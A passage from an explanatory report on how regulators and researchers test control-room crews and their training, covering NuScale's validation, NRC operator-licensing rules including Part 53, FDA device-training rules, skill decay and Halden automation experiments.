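The NRC itself later relied on a ratio to judge whether operators would have time to retry a failed action. Crews had completed the plant's most important human actions in no more than 28% of the available time, so the staff reasoned that an operator who failed at first could probably try twice more. Three attempts at 28% each would take 84% of the time, which would leave almost five minutes to notice the failures and start again if 30 minutes were available, but only about three seconds if 20 seconds were available. Reporting the time left in seconds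 or minutes alongside the ratio would make this difference obvious.

### What two or three crews can show

At first, NRC staff were not satisfied with a minimum of two crews per scenario. They doubted that this gave operators enough opportunities to find problems with the design, or that the results would predict performance at a real plant. O'Hara and colleagues set no fixed number in their guidance. They explain that more crews allow more confidence but cost more, and that a design needs fewer crews if its performance depends less on what people do.

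NuScale argued that its plant depended very little on operators. In the accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand, automatic systems would bring the reactor to a safe state and keep it there for at least 72 hours without operator action. Conventional large reactors depend more on operators, who may have only minutes to respond if, for example, the reactor fails to shut down automatically.

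An operator could also do harm by acting on the wrong reactor, which is easier when one console controls 12. NuScale pointed out that operators must turn a switch for that reactor before they can move its safety equipment from the ordinary controls. If the reactor then reaches a safety limit, the automatic protection overrides them. The staff accepted the small number of crews because of these arguments.

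The plant's design thus makes the validation's small sample less of a safety concern, but the sample is still too small to show how reliably crews perform. If 30% of crews would mishandle a scenario, two randomly chosen crews would both handle it correctly 49% of the time. By the 95% standard used for the device tests in the previous section, two successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 78%, and three successes with a rate of up to about 63%.

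Both crews missed the emergency declaration. If fewer than about 22% of crews would fail a scenario, the chance that two out of two would fail is less than 5%. The missed declaration was therefore probably not rare for crews with that training in that scenario, which is a reason to take it more seriously than a single lapse among dozens of crews.

The 12 scenarios together provide more evidence than any one of them. If crews had a 10% chance of failing in each of 24 independent runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be 92%. But the runs were not independent, because the same three crews took part in all of them, and a capable crew could do well every time. The validation was a good way to find problems that affect most crews in many situations, but it could easily have missed an unusual misunderstanding of one alarm. The NRC acknowledged a similar weakness, noting that harmful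 actions by operators, as opposed to failures to act, were unlikely to appear in such a small sample.

### Crews that expect something to go wrong

Crews in a validation trial know that testers are watching and that something will probably go wrong, whereas operators at a real plant may go months without a serious fault. Bainbridge argued that people cannot watch closely for rare events, so test crews would probably notice problems sooner than plant operators.

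Designers can reduce this difference. In its next validation, NuScale Power plans to vary how long the plant runs normally before the first fault, so that crews cannot predict when the fault will come. It will also tell each crew not to discuss the scenarios with others. These measures make a particular fault harder to predict, but a crew that has faced an emergency in every previous session will still expect another.

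The NRC also warns that participants in a test may try harder because someone is watching, or give the answers they think the testers want. A simulator test may also lack the conflict between safety and production that operators face at a working plant, where shutting down a reactor because of a doubtful alarm may cost the company a great deal of money.

A validation is therefore better evidence of what a crew can do once it suspects a problem than of how soon it would become suspicious on an ordinary night shift. Designers could learn more about how soon crews become suspicious by including long sessions in which nothing happens, and others with only a minor fault that the alarms miss. This would be expensive, because each quiet session would occupy a crew and a simulator for hours and produce little else of use. Research trials, such as those at Halden in Norway, can concentrate on a narrower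 question like this.

### The US460 review

NuScale's later US460 design has one control room for up to six reactors. NRC staff reviewed NuScale's validation plan before the company ran the validation. *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of the NRC's safety evaluation of the October 2023 US460 application, concludes that the plan's acceptance criteria are specific and objective. A future owner may not operate the plant until the NRC finds that the validation and other required checks meet their criteria.

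| | 12-reactor design | US460 |
|---|---|---|
| What the staff reviewed before accepting the design | Plan and results | Plan |
| When the crews run the scenarios | 2018, during the NRC's review | Later, before the plant loads fuel |
| Minimum crews per scenario | Two | Two |

Approving the plan first prevents a designer from choosing convenient criteria after seeing the results, and delaying the validation lets crews test a more complete control room. But the staff accept the design process before anyone has seen a crew use the finished product. If the validation reveals a serious problem, changing the design could be much more expensive, and training may look like an attractive alternative.

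The required final report can state that crews met the criteria "upon initial performance of the scenarios or upon remediation of failures". This wording could lead to the same dispute as in 2019. A successful repeat with a new crew would be good evidence that a remedy works, but a decision to provide more training without another trial would not be.

NuScale Power's March 2024 plan for the US460 includes a useful test of whether operators notice limits. Testers will plant failures and misaligned equipment in the scenarios and observe whether crews detect them and identify the source. The plan also relies on questionnaires in which operators rate their own awareness after each scenario. These are less useful here because an operator who never noticed that a display had frozen could sincerely report excellent awareness of the plant.

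## How regulators review operator training

NuScale responded to the missed emergency declaration with more training. Training is a common remedy when nobody wants to change the design, and regulators have several ways of judging whether it is effective. In a training review, they read the programme's documents, check a sample of records and watch some of the training or the work. They then infer that people who completed the programme can do the whole job, including the parts the reviewers did not observe.

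### The systems approach to training

US nuclear plants use the systems approach to training, which federal regulations define by five elements. The table uses invented examples to show how each element applies to the problem at Salem, an alarm panel that fails silently.

| Element | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Job analysis | Analysts list "discover that the alarm panel has failed" as a task | Whether the list covers failures that give no warning |
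| Learning objectives | "With the panel silent and a tank level out of range, the operator identifies the failed panel within five minutes" | Whether the objective describes something an observer could see |
| Instruction | A lesson on the alarm computer, then a simulator session in which the panel stops without warning | Whether the session took place and the simulator can reproduce the fault |
| Evaluation | An instructor times each operator | The scores, and what happened to anyone who failed |
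| Feedback | The plant revises the course after a shift overlooks a failed panel | Whether events at the plant led to changes |

Each element depends on the one before it, so a reviewer can trace a lesson back to the task that justifies it. But an omission in the job analysis also carries through to the later elements. If the analysts assume that operators will always get a warning when a panel fails, the plant will write no objective and teach no lesson on failures that give no warning. A reviewer who compares the lessons with the analysis will not see the omission, because the two match.

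Reviewers can find such a gap only by comparing the analysis with something outside the programme, such as events at other plants. The silent failure at Callaway two months before Salem's would have been a good reason to add the task. Feedback from the plant's own operators is less likely to help, because a rare failure may not occur there for years.

### Accreditation, requalification and inspection

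The nuclear industry checks its own training programmes first. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island, sends teams to evaluate them, and the National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit them. In its response to comments on new reactor rules, the NRC (2026) noted that it has already approved the board's current process. This saves the agency from repeating the work. However, accreditation applies to a programme rather than to any particular crew, and the institute keeps its evaluation reports confidential.

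Under the rules for existing plants, each licensed operator follows a continuing requalification programme in cycles of no more than two years, with a comprehensive written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. To keep a licence active, operators must also work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Many plants rotate crews so that each spends about one week in five or six in training.

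NRC inspectors based at the plants have traditionally watched crews in the simulator and in the control room. Specialists from the agency's regional offices also examine each requalification programme periodically. They read a sample of the tests, grades and remedial training records, and watch the plant's evaluators grade a crew. If the evaluators miss an error that the inspectors catch, the plant's other grades become less credible.

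Inspectors who read only a sample of records can easily miss a problem. Suppose a plant has 60 operators, and the records of three contain evidence of a serious weakness. An inspector who reads ten records at random has only a 43% chance of picking at least one of the three. Inspectors can improve the odds by choosing people who have failed before or recently returned to work, but a weakness that never produced a failing grade will not show up in the records.

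### When records and performance disagree

At Salem, the records the NRC reviewed showed no training on a loss of the alarm panel, yet the crews coped well without the panel in the simulator. An inspector who relied only on the simulator sessions could have concluded that the crews needed no further training, but the sessions did not test whether the crews would discover that the panel had failed.

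The opposite disagreement occurred in NuScale's validation, where the crews had done well enough in training to take part but still missed the emergency declaration. Their training records were accurate, as far as anyone knows, but did not cover that combination of conditions.

### What Part 53 changes

The NRC approved a new set of reactor rules, Part 53, on 25 March 2026 (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The rules took effect on 29 April and are optional, so a company can still apply under the older ones (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). The older rules fix a minimum number of licensed operators per shift, whereas under Part 53 the applicant analyses the work and proposes its own staffing plan for the NRC's approval.

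The biggest change for operators is that self-reliant-mitigation facilities, as the NRC calls them, use generally licensed reactor operators. The law firm Perkins Coie describes these facilities as plants that meet the safety criteria without relying on people to limit the effects of an accident. Under a general licence, the regulations authorise anyone who meets the conditions, so the NRC does not decide on each person's application. Other Part 53 plants still need individually licensed operators.

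| | Existing rules | Part 53, individual licence | Part 53, general licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC decision on each operator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Control manipulations required in training | At least five | No fixed number | Some, but no fixed number |
| Longest interval between full requalification examinations | 24 months | 24 months | Set in the company's approved programme |
| Licence renewal | Every six years | Every six years | No individual licence to renew |
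| Who keeps examination records | NRC for initial examinations, the plant for requalification | The plant | The plant |

eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* requires companies to base the training of these operators on the systems approach. The NRC must approve both the training and examination programmes before anyone uses them. The first examination must test a representative sample of the knowledge, skills and abilities the job requires, and NRC staff must have the opportunity to attend. An operator who fails or does not complete requalification must stop work until they have finished any necessary remedial training and passed a retake.

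With general licensees, the regulator approves the method of testing and relies on the company to apply it. This is reasonable if the plant can stay safe in an accident without operator action, because an operator who misunderstands an alarm then has less opportunity to cause harm. NRC staff accepted so few crews in NuScale's validation for the same reason. But this reasoning depends on the safety analysis having anticipated the accident, and an operator's understanding matters most in accidents that the analysis did not anticipate.

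The rules also let a company waive all or part of a general licensee's examination, as long as the waiver follows the company's approved programme. For individual licences, the NRC allowed waivers only for the initial examination, and only for people with recent operating experience at a comparable plant. How easily a general licensee could skip an examination will depend on what the NRC accepts in each programme.

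The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to drop the new rules' requirement to keep operators' examination answers, pointing out that the US Navy does not keep them. The NRC refused because it wants to be able to audit the results. The answers would also help a training review because they show which subjects an operator got wrong, which an overall score does not.

The institute also objected to a requirement to correct simulator faults "promptly". The NRC kept the word but allowed for delays such as waiting for parts. It argued that operators who learn from a faulty simulator may expect the real plant to behave the same way. For instance, if a simulator's alarm always sounds when a pump fails, but the plant's alarm depends on a sensor that may have failed too, each training session strengthens the false expectation that the alarm will always sound.

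Accreditation may also take longer to settle for new kinds of reactor. A company can use the board's current process, but the NRC has not yet reviewed an accreditation programme designed for operators of advanced reactors.

### Changes to the rules for existing plants

The NRC has already changed how it examines operators at existing plants. *The Future of Operator Licensing*, a set of NRC slides from February 2026, reports that the agency has moved its questions on reactor fundamentals into each plant's own written examination. It also now grades errors in the operating test more closely according to their importance for safety.

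As of February, the NRC expected to propose larger changes to its operator-licensing rules, known as Part 55, in April. The July licensing proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, does not include these changes, since Part 55 is not among the parts of the regulations it would amend.

In September, the agency published another proposal, which would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that it would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff" and reduce routine record-keeping. The summary gives no details of this flexibility. If it means fewer fixed requirements and more programmes that companies design themselves, the rules for existing plants would move closer to Part 53. Cutting records could save staff time, but inspectors would have less to compare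 with what they see in the simulator. The current requirements remain in force until the NRC adopts a final rule.

### The FDA's rules on training in device trials

The FDA treats training as part of the device, like the screen, controls and instructions. A human factors validation test therefore tests the training as well as the equipment, and the FDA considers the test invalid if participants receive different training from real users. The FDA does not review hospitals' training programmes.

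Suppose the manufacturer of the sepsis alert gives each participant a 45-minute lesson with an instructor, but hospitals will show their nurses only a ten-minute video. The participants might do very well, but their results would be weak evidence of how well those nurses would do. If the manufacturer expects most users to have little or no training, participants should not get any either.

As with knowledge tasks, the FDA wants a gap between training and testing, and it suggests waiting at least a day if forgetting the training could cause a dangerous error. For devices used at home, the manufacturer may let participants take the instructions away and read them before the test, if real users could do the same. The manufacturer should describe in its test plan what the training covers, how instructors deliver it and how long the gap is.

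If participants make errors on critical tasks, the manufacturer needs data to show that "additional training" would help. Without this rule, a manufacturer could blame almost any error on inexperience and leave a confusing screen unchanged.

### Why the NRC accepted training that nobody had tested

For NuScale's missed declaration, however, the NRC accepted extra training without a test. Chowdhury describes this case as unique, because NuScale generally checked its other corrections with the same kind of test that had revealed the problem.

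One of the staff's reasons was that the plant's future owner would be responsible for training. The NRC can look at that training again later, because it oversees the owner's programme and the operators' examinations and can watch crews requalify. The FDA has no comparable control over how each hospital teaches people to use a device once it has allowed the device on the market, so it is sensible for the FDA to ask for evidence earlier.

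The NRC staff's doubts about retesting crews right after remedial training would apply to device testing too. A device manufacturer can avoid the problem by recruiting 15 new people, which is much easier than training a new reactor crew. This difference explains why the NRC was more lenient, but it does not make the training more likely to work.

The staff also pointed to experience at existing reactors. The FDA might find such evidence useful but probably insufficient. Crews at those reactors may have improved after training, but they were not watching 12 reactors from one room, and NuScale's crews had failed only under an unusual set of conditions. The NRC's later checks would settle the matter only if they included similar conditions. Examinations cover a sample of the job, so an owner could run a good programme for years without ever testing this particular declaration. The NRC could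 have prevented this by requiring the owner to test it on a newly trained crew.

### The gap in hospitals

In hospitals, no single organisation reviews the evidence on both the design of an alarm and the competence of the person who answers it. The FDA's review covers only the device, and state licensing boards do not test nurses and physicians on the monitors used in their wards. The hospital chooses the training, and accreditors check that the hospital has arrangements for it.

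The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, made alarms one of its national safety goals in 2014. From 2016, the goal required hospitals to teach staff the purpose and proper operation of the alarm systems they were responsible for. It did not set a test, a pass mark or an interval for repeating the training. Surveyors visit wards, read records and question staff, so they can discover that a nurse does not know how to change an alarm limit, but they are much less likely to be present when a monitor gives a misleading reading.

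This division also weakens the FDA's rule that the training in a validation test must match real training. A manufacturer can describe the training it intends to provide, but a hospital may shorten it, have a senior nurse give it instead, or skip it for temporary staff. The hospital's users will then have been trained differently from the people in the test. Nobody has to report the difference to the FDA, and the accreditor may never see the manufacturer's test.

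Hospitals have good reasons to want this freedom. A ward may use dozens of devices, and its staff already know many of them. A requalification programme like the one for reactor operators would take nurses away from patients for weeks each year. It would be more practical to focus on the few limits that could cause serious harm. The manufacturer would tell the hospital what training its test participants received and which errors they still made. The hospital would record how its own training differed, then run a short drill on those errors.

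### How quickly trained skills fade

The FDA's gap of an hour or a few days is shorter than the time users may have to remember their training. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined results from 53 articles on many kinds of task. People who had gone more than a year without practice performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of training. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 92% of trainees had performed better at the end of training than the average person did after this break. Performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and remembering when an alarm is unreliable is a mental task.

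Studies of resuscitation training are a closer comparison, because staff learn to use a device and respond to a rare emergency. In *Evaluation of Staff's Retention of ACLS and BLS Skills*, Smith, Gilcreast and Pierce (2008) tested nurses after courses in basic and advanced life support. The advanced course includes reading heart rhythms and using a defibrillator.

| Time since training | Passed basic skills test | Passed advanced skills test |
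|---|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 63% | 30% |
| 12 months | 58% | 14% |

The nurses remembered the theory much better than they performed the skills. Nurses who would struggle in an emergency could therefore have passed a comprehension test at 12 months. Certificates for these courses normally last two years, so a hospital's records could list all its staff as qualified when most would fail the advanced test.

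More frequent practice helps. Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-Quality CPR Skills*, randomly assigned people to practise resuscitation on a manikin at different intervals. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly gave excellent CPR, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months, 21% every six months and 15% once a year. The monthly group had only 26 people, so its figure is less certain than the others, but the gap is large.

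These percentages do not apply directly to alarms. Chest compressions are a physical skill with a fixed technique, whereas a nurse who doubts a low sepsis score has to notice that something is missing and then decide what to do. Nurses also see alarms every day, but Bainbridge's argument suggests that routine alarms give them little practice with the rare case in which an alarm fails to sound.

The studies give hospitals a reason to spread training out. A one-hour annual class for 30 nurses takes 30 hours of staff time, and so do monthly five-minute drills. Each drill could present a different failure, such as a missing blood test one month and a disconnected sensor the next. If the hospital recorded how each nurse responded before any reminder, it could also see how much they had forgotten since the last drill.

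## Experiments with nuclear control-room crews

A regulatory acceptance trial tests whether crews can cope with one finished control room, but does not show which of its features helped or hindered them. To find out, researchers change one feature at a time, such as how alarms appear or how much of the work is automatic, and compare how crews perform with each version. Much of this research has taken place at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, an international programme with its own control-room simulator.

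### Fewer alarms, little change in performance

More than 100 alarms came on in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident. Designers have since tried to make such floods manageable by removing less useful alarms and displaying the rest better. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2000) tested both ideas at Halden for the NRC, which published the results as *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*. The participants were 12 professional operators from the Loviisa plant in Finland, working in pairs. The researchers varied three features of the alarm system:

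| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Display | About 1,400 alarms on tiles; tiles for important alarms plus message lists; alarms built into diagrams of the plant plus message lists |
| Processing | All alarms shown; nuisance alarms removed, leaving about half; redundant alarms removed as well, leaving about a quarter |
| Removed alarms | On a separate list, without a sound; hidden until an operator asks for them |

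Nuisance alarms included brief flickers and alarms from equipment that was not running. An alarm for a high water level became redundant once the alarm for a very high level was on.

The researchers combined these features into eight alarm systems. Each crew used every system twice, once in a simple scenario and once in a complex one, for 96 runs in all. An expert checked the crew's actions against a list prepared in advance, and the researchers compared the plant's readings with ideal ones. They also stopped each scenario three times, blanked the screens, and asked the operators what had happened, what was happening and what would happen next.

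Every crew detected the faults and handled them well. The choice of alarm system had no significant effect on the plant's readings. It had a few modest effects on the operators' actions, workload and situation awareness, most of which depended on the complexity of the scenario. Some of these effects may be due to chance, because the researchers ran many comparisons and used a 10% significance threshold rather than the usual 5%.

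The operators' preferences were much clearer. Ten of the 12 liked the greatest reduction in alarms best, and all 12 ranked no reduction last. Eight preferred the mixture of tiles and lists. Ten would rather call up hidden alarms than have them on a separate list, which they said contained little of use and could distract them.

O'Hara and colleagues think performance varied so little because all the designs were good and the operators adapted to them. When a message list filled up, for example, operators stopped reading it and looked at the tiles. This is plausible, but with only six crews the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

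The experiment also provides little evidence about whether operators understand the limits of alarm processing, because they did not identify any important information that the processing had removed, though several worried that it might remove some. One operator preferred the greatest reduction but said he was assuming that the logic was completely correct. Operators also opposed letting individuals change the amount of processing during a shift, because a colleague who did not know about the change could misread the situation. To test whether operators understand the limits, researchers would have to include a scenario in which the processing hides an important alarm.

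### The lumberjack dispute

Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people badly prepared for its failures has led to a more specific prediction, called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. As automation takes over more of a task, routine performance should improve and workload fall, but people should lose situation awareness and do worse when the automation fails.

The main evidence for it is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, which combined 18 studies. Each study varied the degree of automation and measured routine performance, along with situation awareness, performance after an unexpected failure, or both. The combined results matched the prediction on all four measures. However, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later acknowledged in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the meta-analysis lacked studies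 of real operators in complex workplaces.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among eight licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The crews followed a computerised procedure at four degrees of automation, one of them manual. Each scenario began with a test of the plant's pressure relief system, during which a relief valve stuck open and the automated procedure could not continue. The crew's best response was to close a second valve, the block valve. Another fault and then an automatic reactor shutdown each brought the relief system back into use, so a crew that had not closed the block valve risked losing coolant.

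| Measure | Predicted effect of more automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Better | Not measured |
| Workload | Lower | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness | Worse | Better |
| Performance after a failure | Worse | No significant effect |

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the effect, partly because the fault was a broken valve and the automated procedure software had worked as intended. Software that helps a crew manage faults could well improve their response to a broken valve but worsen their response when the software itself suggests a wrong step.

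The critics also questioned the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers scored how closely these ratings matched those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. In a 2024 rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson argue that no measure of situation awareness is sufficiently validated for this kind of work. They add that the stuck valve caused trouble throughout the scenario, so operators did not have to recall an isolated event. This answers a concern about memory, but not the objection that the ratings measured the wrong kind of knowledge.

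The researchers accept that eight crews may have been too few to reveal differences in performance, so they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The larger analysis had a statistical power of 94%, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. It still found no significant effect on response time or task performance, though it could have missed a smaller effect.

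The operators felt more out of touch with the plant as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues think this deserved more weight. Skraaning and Jamieson suggest that the operators may simply have disliked the new automation or been unfamiliar with it. The alarm experiment gives some support to Skraaning and Jamieson's caution, because operators in it had strong preferences among systems that hardly affected their performance.

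Another objection was that crews met a stuck valve in all four scenarios and could have learned the solution. According to Skraaning and Jamieson, some crews never discovered the block valve solution, and crews varied in when they applied it or reused it in later scenarios. Experienced operators may therefore need practice in several different situations before they reliably use a solution they have already seen.

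The experiment suggests that more automation does not always make licensed crews worse at handling plant faults. It does not show whether crews would notice faulty automation, and it cannot test the whole trade-off because it did not measure routine performance.

### When the procedure software is wrong

Halden researchers have also tested procedure software that makes mistakes. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles* (Bye, 2020) describes a system that marks a step with a green tick if the plant meets the required condition and a red cross if it does not. The researchers made the system show some wrong ticks and some wrong crosses.

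Unlicensed operators tested at a training centre noticed the false crosses but missed the false ticks. A cross gives the operator a reason to investigate, whereas a tick suggests it is safe to continue. In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything and did not show the same weakness. The plant's operating rules required this checking, and its crews had trained in it.

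Bye gives no participant numbers, and the two groups differed in their training and working rules as well as their licences, so the comparison cannot show what protected the plant crew. The habit of checking is a likely explanation, though, and it would protect even someone who did not suspect the software.

Checking takes time, and Bye asks how it affects workload. Checking every step of a 40-step procedure, at 15 seconds each, would add ten minutes. A plant could save some of that time by requiring checks only where a false tick would lead to a dangerous action or omission, if it could identify those steps in advance.

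Plants can also have someone outside the immediate work look for mistakes. Many have a shift technical advisor for this purpose, but in a Halden study with Swedish operators, the advisor did not improve the crew's overall performance. Bye suggests that advisors became ordinary members of the team and took on tasks from the supervisor. The advisors seemed to have a better overview when they watched the crew on video from another room.

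Good teamwork may matter most when the procedures do not fit the situation. In another experiment that Bye describes, researchers rated how well crews thought together, which included consulting one another and sharing leadership. In a complex accident, crews with higher ratings tended to diagnose the problem faster (the correlation between rating and diagnosis time was −0.60), but in a typical accident the correlation was almost zero. The results suggest that a crew's performance in a typical accident is a poor guide to how it will handle an unusual one, though they do not prove that better teamwork caused the faster diagnoses.

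### Kinds of automation failure

Jamieson and Skraaning's critics counted only software errors as automation failures. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue that this definition is too narrow because automation can cause serious trouble while working as its designers intended. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, for example, an automatic flight-control function acted on unreliable input, and the pilots could not control the aircraft.

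They sort failures into four types, which *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes in detail. The examples and lessons below illustrate these types but are not part of their scheme.

| Type | Example | What operators might practise |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure: the automation stops working or gives wrong output | An alarm computer loses power | Noticing the loss and using other displays |
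| Systemic failure: the automation works as designed but has bad input, conflicts with another system or meets conditions outside its design | A controller keeps a tank full and so hides a leak | Looking for signs that the controller is compensating, such as an unusually high flow into the tank |
| Interaction breakdown: the design hides or misrepresents what the automation is doing | A controller changes mode without a clear signal | Finding out which mode is active before relying on it |
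| Human or organisational slip: someone sets up or uses the automation wrongly | A technician enters the wrong setpoint | Checking settings after maintenance |

The types can overlap. At Salem, the probable keyboard error was a slip, but the lack of any sign that the alarms had stopped was an interaction breakdown. Training people to type the right command would address only the slip.

Operators need to know what can delay an alarm as well as how often it is wrong. When a tank has a hidden leak, a working controller can delay the low-level alarm by making up the loss until the leak grows too large. The alarm may be accurate during that time, because the level really is normal.

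In most laboratory experiments, automation fails at random, so participants can learn only how often it fails. Skraaning and Jamieson agree with another researcher that operators in real workplaces also learn the circumstances in which automation is likely to fail. Experiments with random failures may therefore underestimate what experienced operators know, and may not show what happens when a familiar system fails in an unfamiliar way.

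Driving research has a similar gap. Skraaning and Jamieson report that Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and matched 93 failure events to the scheme, but found only two studies that included systemic failures. Most of the events involved the automation entering an unexpected or hidden mode.

Skraaning and Jamieson developed the scheme to help researchers choose more realistic failures for experiments. *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a way to improve training scenarios, and it could also do that. A training department could check whether its simulator sessions include all four types, or only the obvious case in which the automation switches off with a warning.

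The scheme does not show how to teach people about these failures. Skraaning and Jamieson question whether training that focuses on following procedures prepares crews for systemic failures, which may require them to solve a new problem. They mention research by DeGuzman and Donmez suggesting that people may understand automation better if training emphasises their own responsibilities rather than the automation's limitations. Skraaning and Jamieson endorse this approach only cautiously because they are not training specialists.

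A responsibility such as "Confirm the tank level on a second instrument before you stop the pump" is also easier to turn into a habit than a warning that "the level sensor may be unreliable", because it specifies what to do and when. But a list of responsibilities can omit a necessary check if its writers did not foresee a particular failure, so operators probably need to learn the reasons for the checks as well.

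Halden has begun to test how systemic failures affect operators, in experiments where each operator works alone on a simulated small reactor. In one kind of scenario, the automation masks a fault in the plant and keeps controlling toward its normal target, while another automatic system counteracts it. The researchers first want to find out whether such failures make operators perform worse, and then test remedies. A programme from IFE (2024), the Norwegian institute that runs Halden, listed a talk on the second experiment for a meeting in May 2025.

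### Showing what the automation is doing

A display could make a hidden failure easier to notice by showing what the automation is doing and why. Designers often call this transparency, but engineers in some fields use the word to mean nearly the opposite, that a system works so smoothly that users do not notice it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish the two meanings in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear*. The difference matters when a company promises a regulator that its automation will be transparent, because operators need automation they can inspect.

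Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator to test displays that let crews inspect the automation. In two of them, the displays showed what automatic controllers, safety interlocks and other functions were doing to individual pieces of equipment, and the crews appeared to benefit. In the other, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays to explain its actions, and the researchers did not find the same benefits.

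One possible reason is that a controller's effect on a valve takes up little screen space and is easy to compare with the valve's position. To check an automated procedure, the operator has to follow a sequence of decisions while the plant keeps changing. More information about each decision may then add reading without making mistakes easier to find.

NuScale's operators asked to see every step of an automatic sequence. The request is sensible, but given this uncertainty, the designers would still need to test the new display with a sequence that goes wrong. If operators can explain each step afterwards but do not intervene in time, the display has improved their understanding without solving the safety problem.

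Evidence from other fields does not settle the question either. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed experiments on a prominent model of transparency, which US military researchers developed for software that works alongside people. More transparency sometimes improved performance and trust, but the effects were inconsistent, and the evidence for better situation awareness was weak. The experiments also put different information on displays meant to represent the same level of the model.

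### Alarms that show uncertainty

A display can also tell operators how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose that 30 of every 100 alarms are real. A system that weighs the evidence behind each alarm might divide them as follows:

| Label | Alarms | Real alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Likely | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Possible | 75 | 10 | 13% |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 30% |

If operators cannot check the alarms and both kinds of error are equally harmful, they should respond to the "likely" alarms and ignore the "possible" ones. They will be right 85% of the time, compared with 70% if they ignore every alarm. The labels therefore give them useful information that a single reliability figure does not.

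In a nuclear plant, however, missing a real event may be much worse than responding to a false alarm. Operators who ignore the "possible" alarms will miss ten of the 30 real events. The label needs to come with a rule for responding, such as checking a second instrument within two minutes. Operators also need to know that "possible" describes the strength of the evidence, not the seriousness of the event, since a "possible" alarm may warn of the worst accident.

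The Loviisa operators' dislike of the separate list suggests that operators may also come to regard "possible" alarms as clutter, and if so, they may stop looking at them. This evidence is indirect, because the list contained less important alarms rather than less certain ones. An experiment on these alarms should therefore count how many real events operators miss at each level, as well as ask whether they like the labels.

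### Students in place of operators

Licensed crews are scarce and expensive. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project* reports that one licensed crew took part in studies at the Halden simulator in 2022 and seven in 2023. The NRC's Human Performance Test Facility therefore often uses people with no nuclear experience and simplifies the work so they can do it.

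In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues describe an experiment with 45 participants from the University of Central Florida, who received course credit. Each participant played a reactor operator during a simulated loss of electrical power, while two researchers played the rest of the crew. A computerised procedure helped with 25 steps. Participants also had to watch 12 gauges and respond when a reading fell too low.

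The participants worked with two degrees of automation. With one, they had to approve or override the software's decision before it could continue. With the other, the software went ahead unless they stopped it within a set time. The researchers told them the automation was highly reliable but not perfect, and made it give the wrong result on two of the 17 steps that involved checking an instrument or control.

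The higher degree of automation did not consistently reduce workload, although the researchers had expected it to. Across this experiment and a later one with a harder task, participants sometimes felt more rushed when the software could proceed without their approval. They responded faster in some tasks but not others. Their trust in the automation did not differ significantly between the two versions.

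The first experiment does not show whether participants caught the two wrong results, which is the most important evidence on whether people act on a known limit. It measured performance by reaction time, and a participant who quickly accepts a wrong answer has a better reaction time than one who stops to investigate. The later experiment also measured accuracy and dependence on the automation.

People who expected automation to be perfect reported a higher workload, and their performance varied more. This correlation does not show that the expectation caused the difficulties. Watkins and colleagues suggest that training could address such expectations. Participants in the first experiment filled in the attitude questionnaire before their training, so a warning that this particular system was imperfect may not have changed their general view of automation.

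Students can reasonably stand in for operators in some experiments. Earlier studies at the facility found that novices and former operators had similar workloads when they checked instruments, watched for changes and operated controls, although the researchers had removed 43% of the controls to make the task manageable for novices. In Rasmussen's terms, these tasks rely on skills and rules. Students are much less suitable for testing knowledge-based behaviour, because they cannot draw on an operator's understanding of the plant when the automation's output makes no sense.

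### How to test machine-learning advice

Software that learns from plant data could diagnose faults that its designers never wrote rules for, but it could also make errors that are hard for operators to anticipate. Skraaning and Jamieson mention a case, described by Cummings, in which an AI vision system dismissed sensor information that did not match expectations. A diagnostic program in a control room might similarly give too little weight to the one reading that points to an unusual fault.

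Halden's experiments suggest how to design a trial of such software. The crews should be licensed, because operators without licences missed false ticks that a plant crew, trained to check everything, caught. The software should miss some real faults and report some false ones. As in the proposed tests of sepsis software, some participants should work without advice for comparison. Researchers should record beforehand what each crew knows about the software's limits, without hinting at the fault to come.

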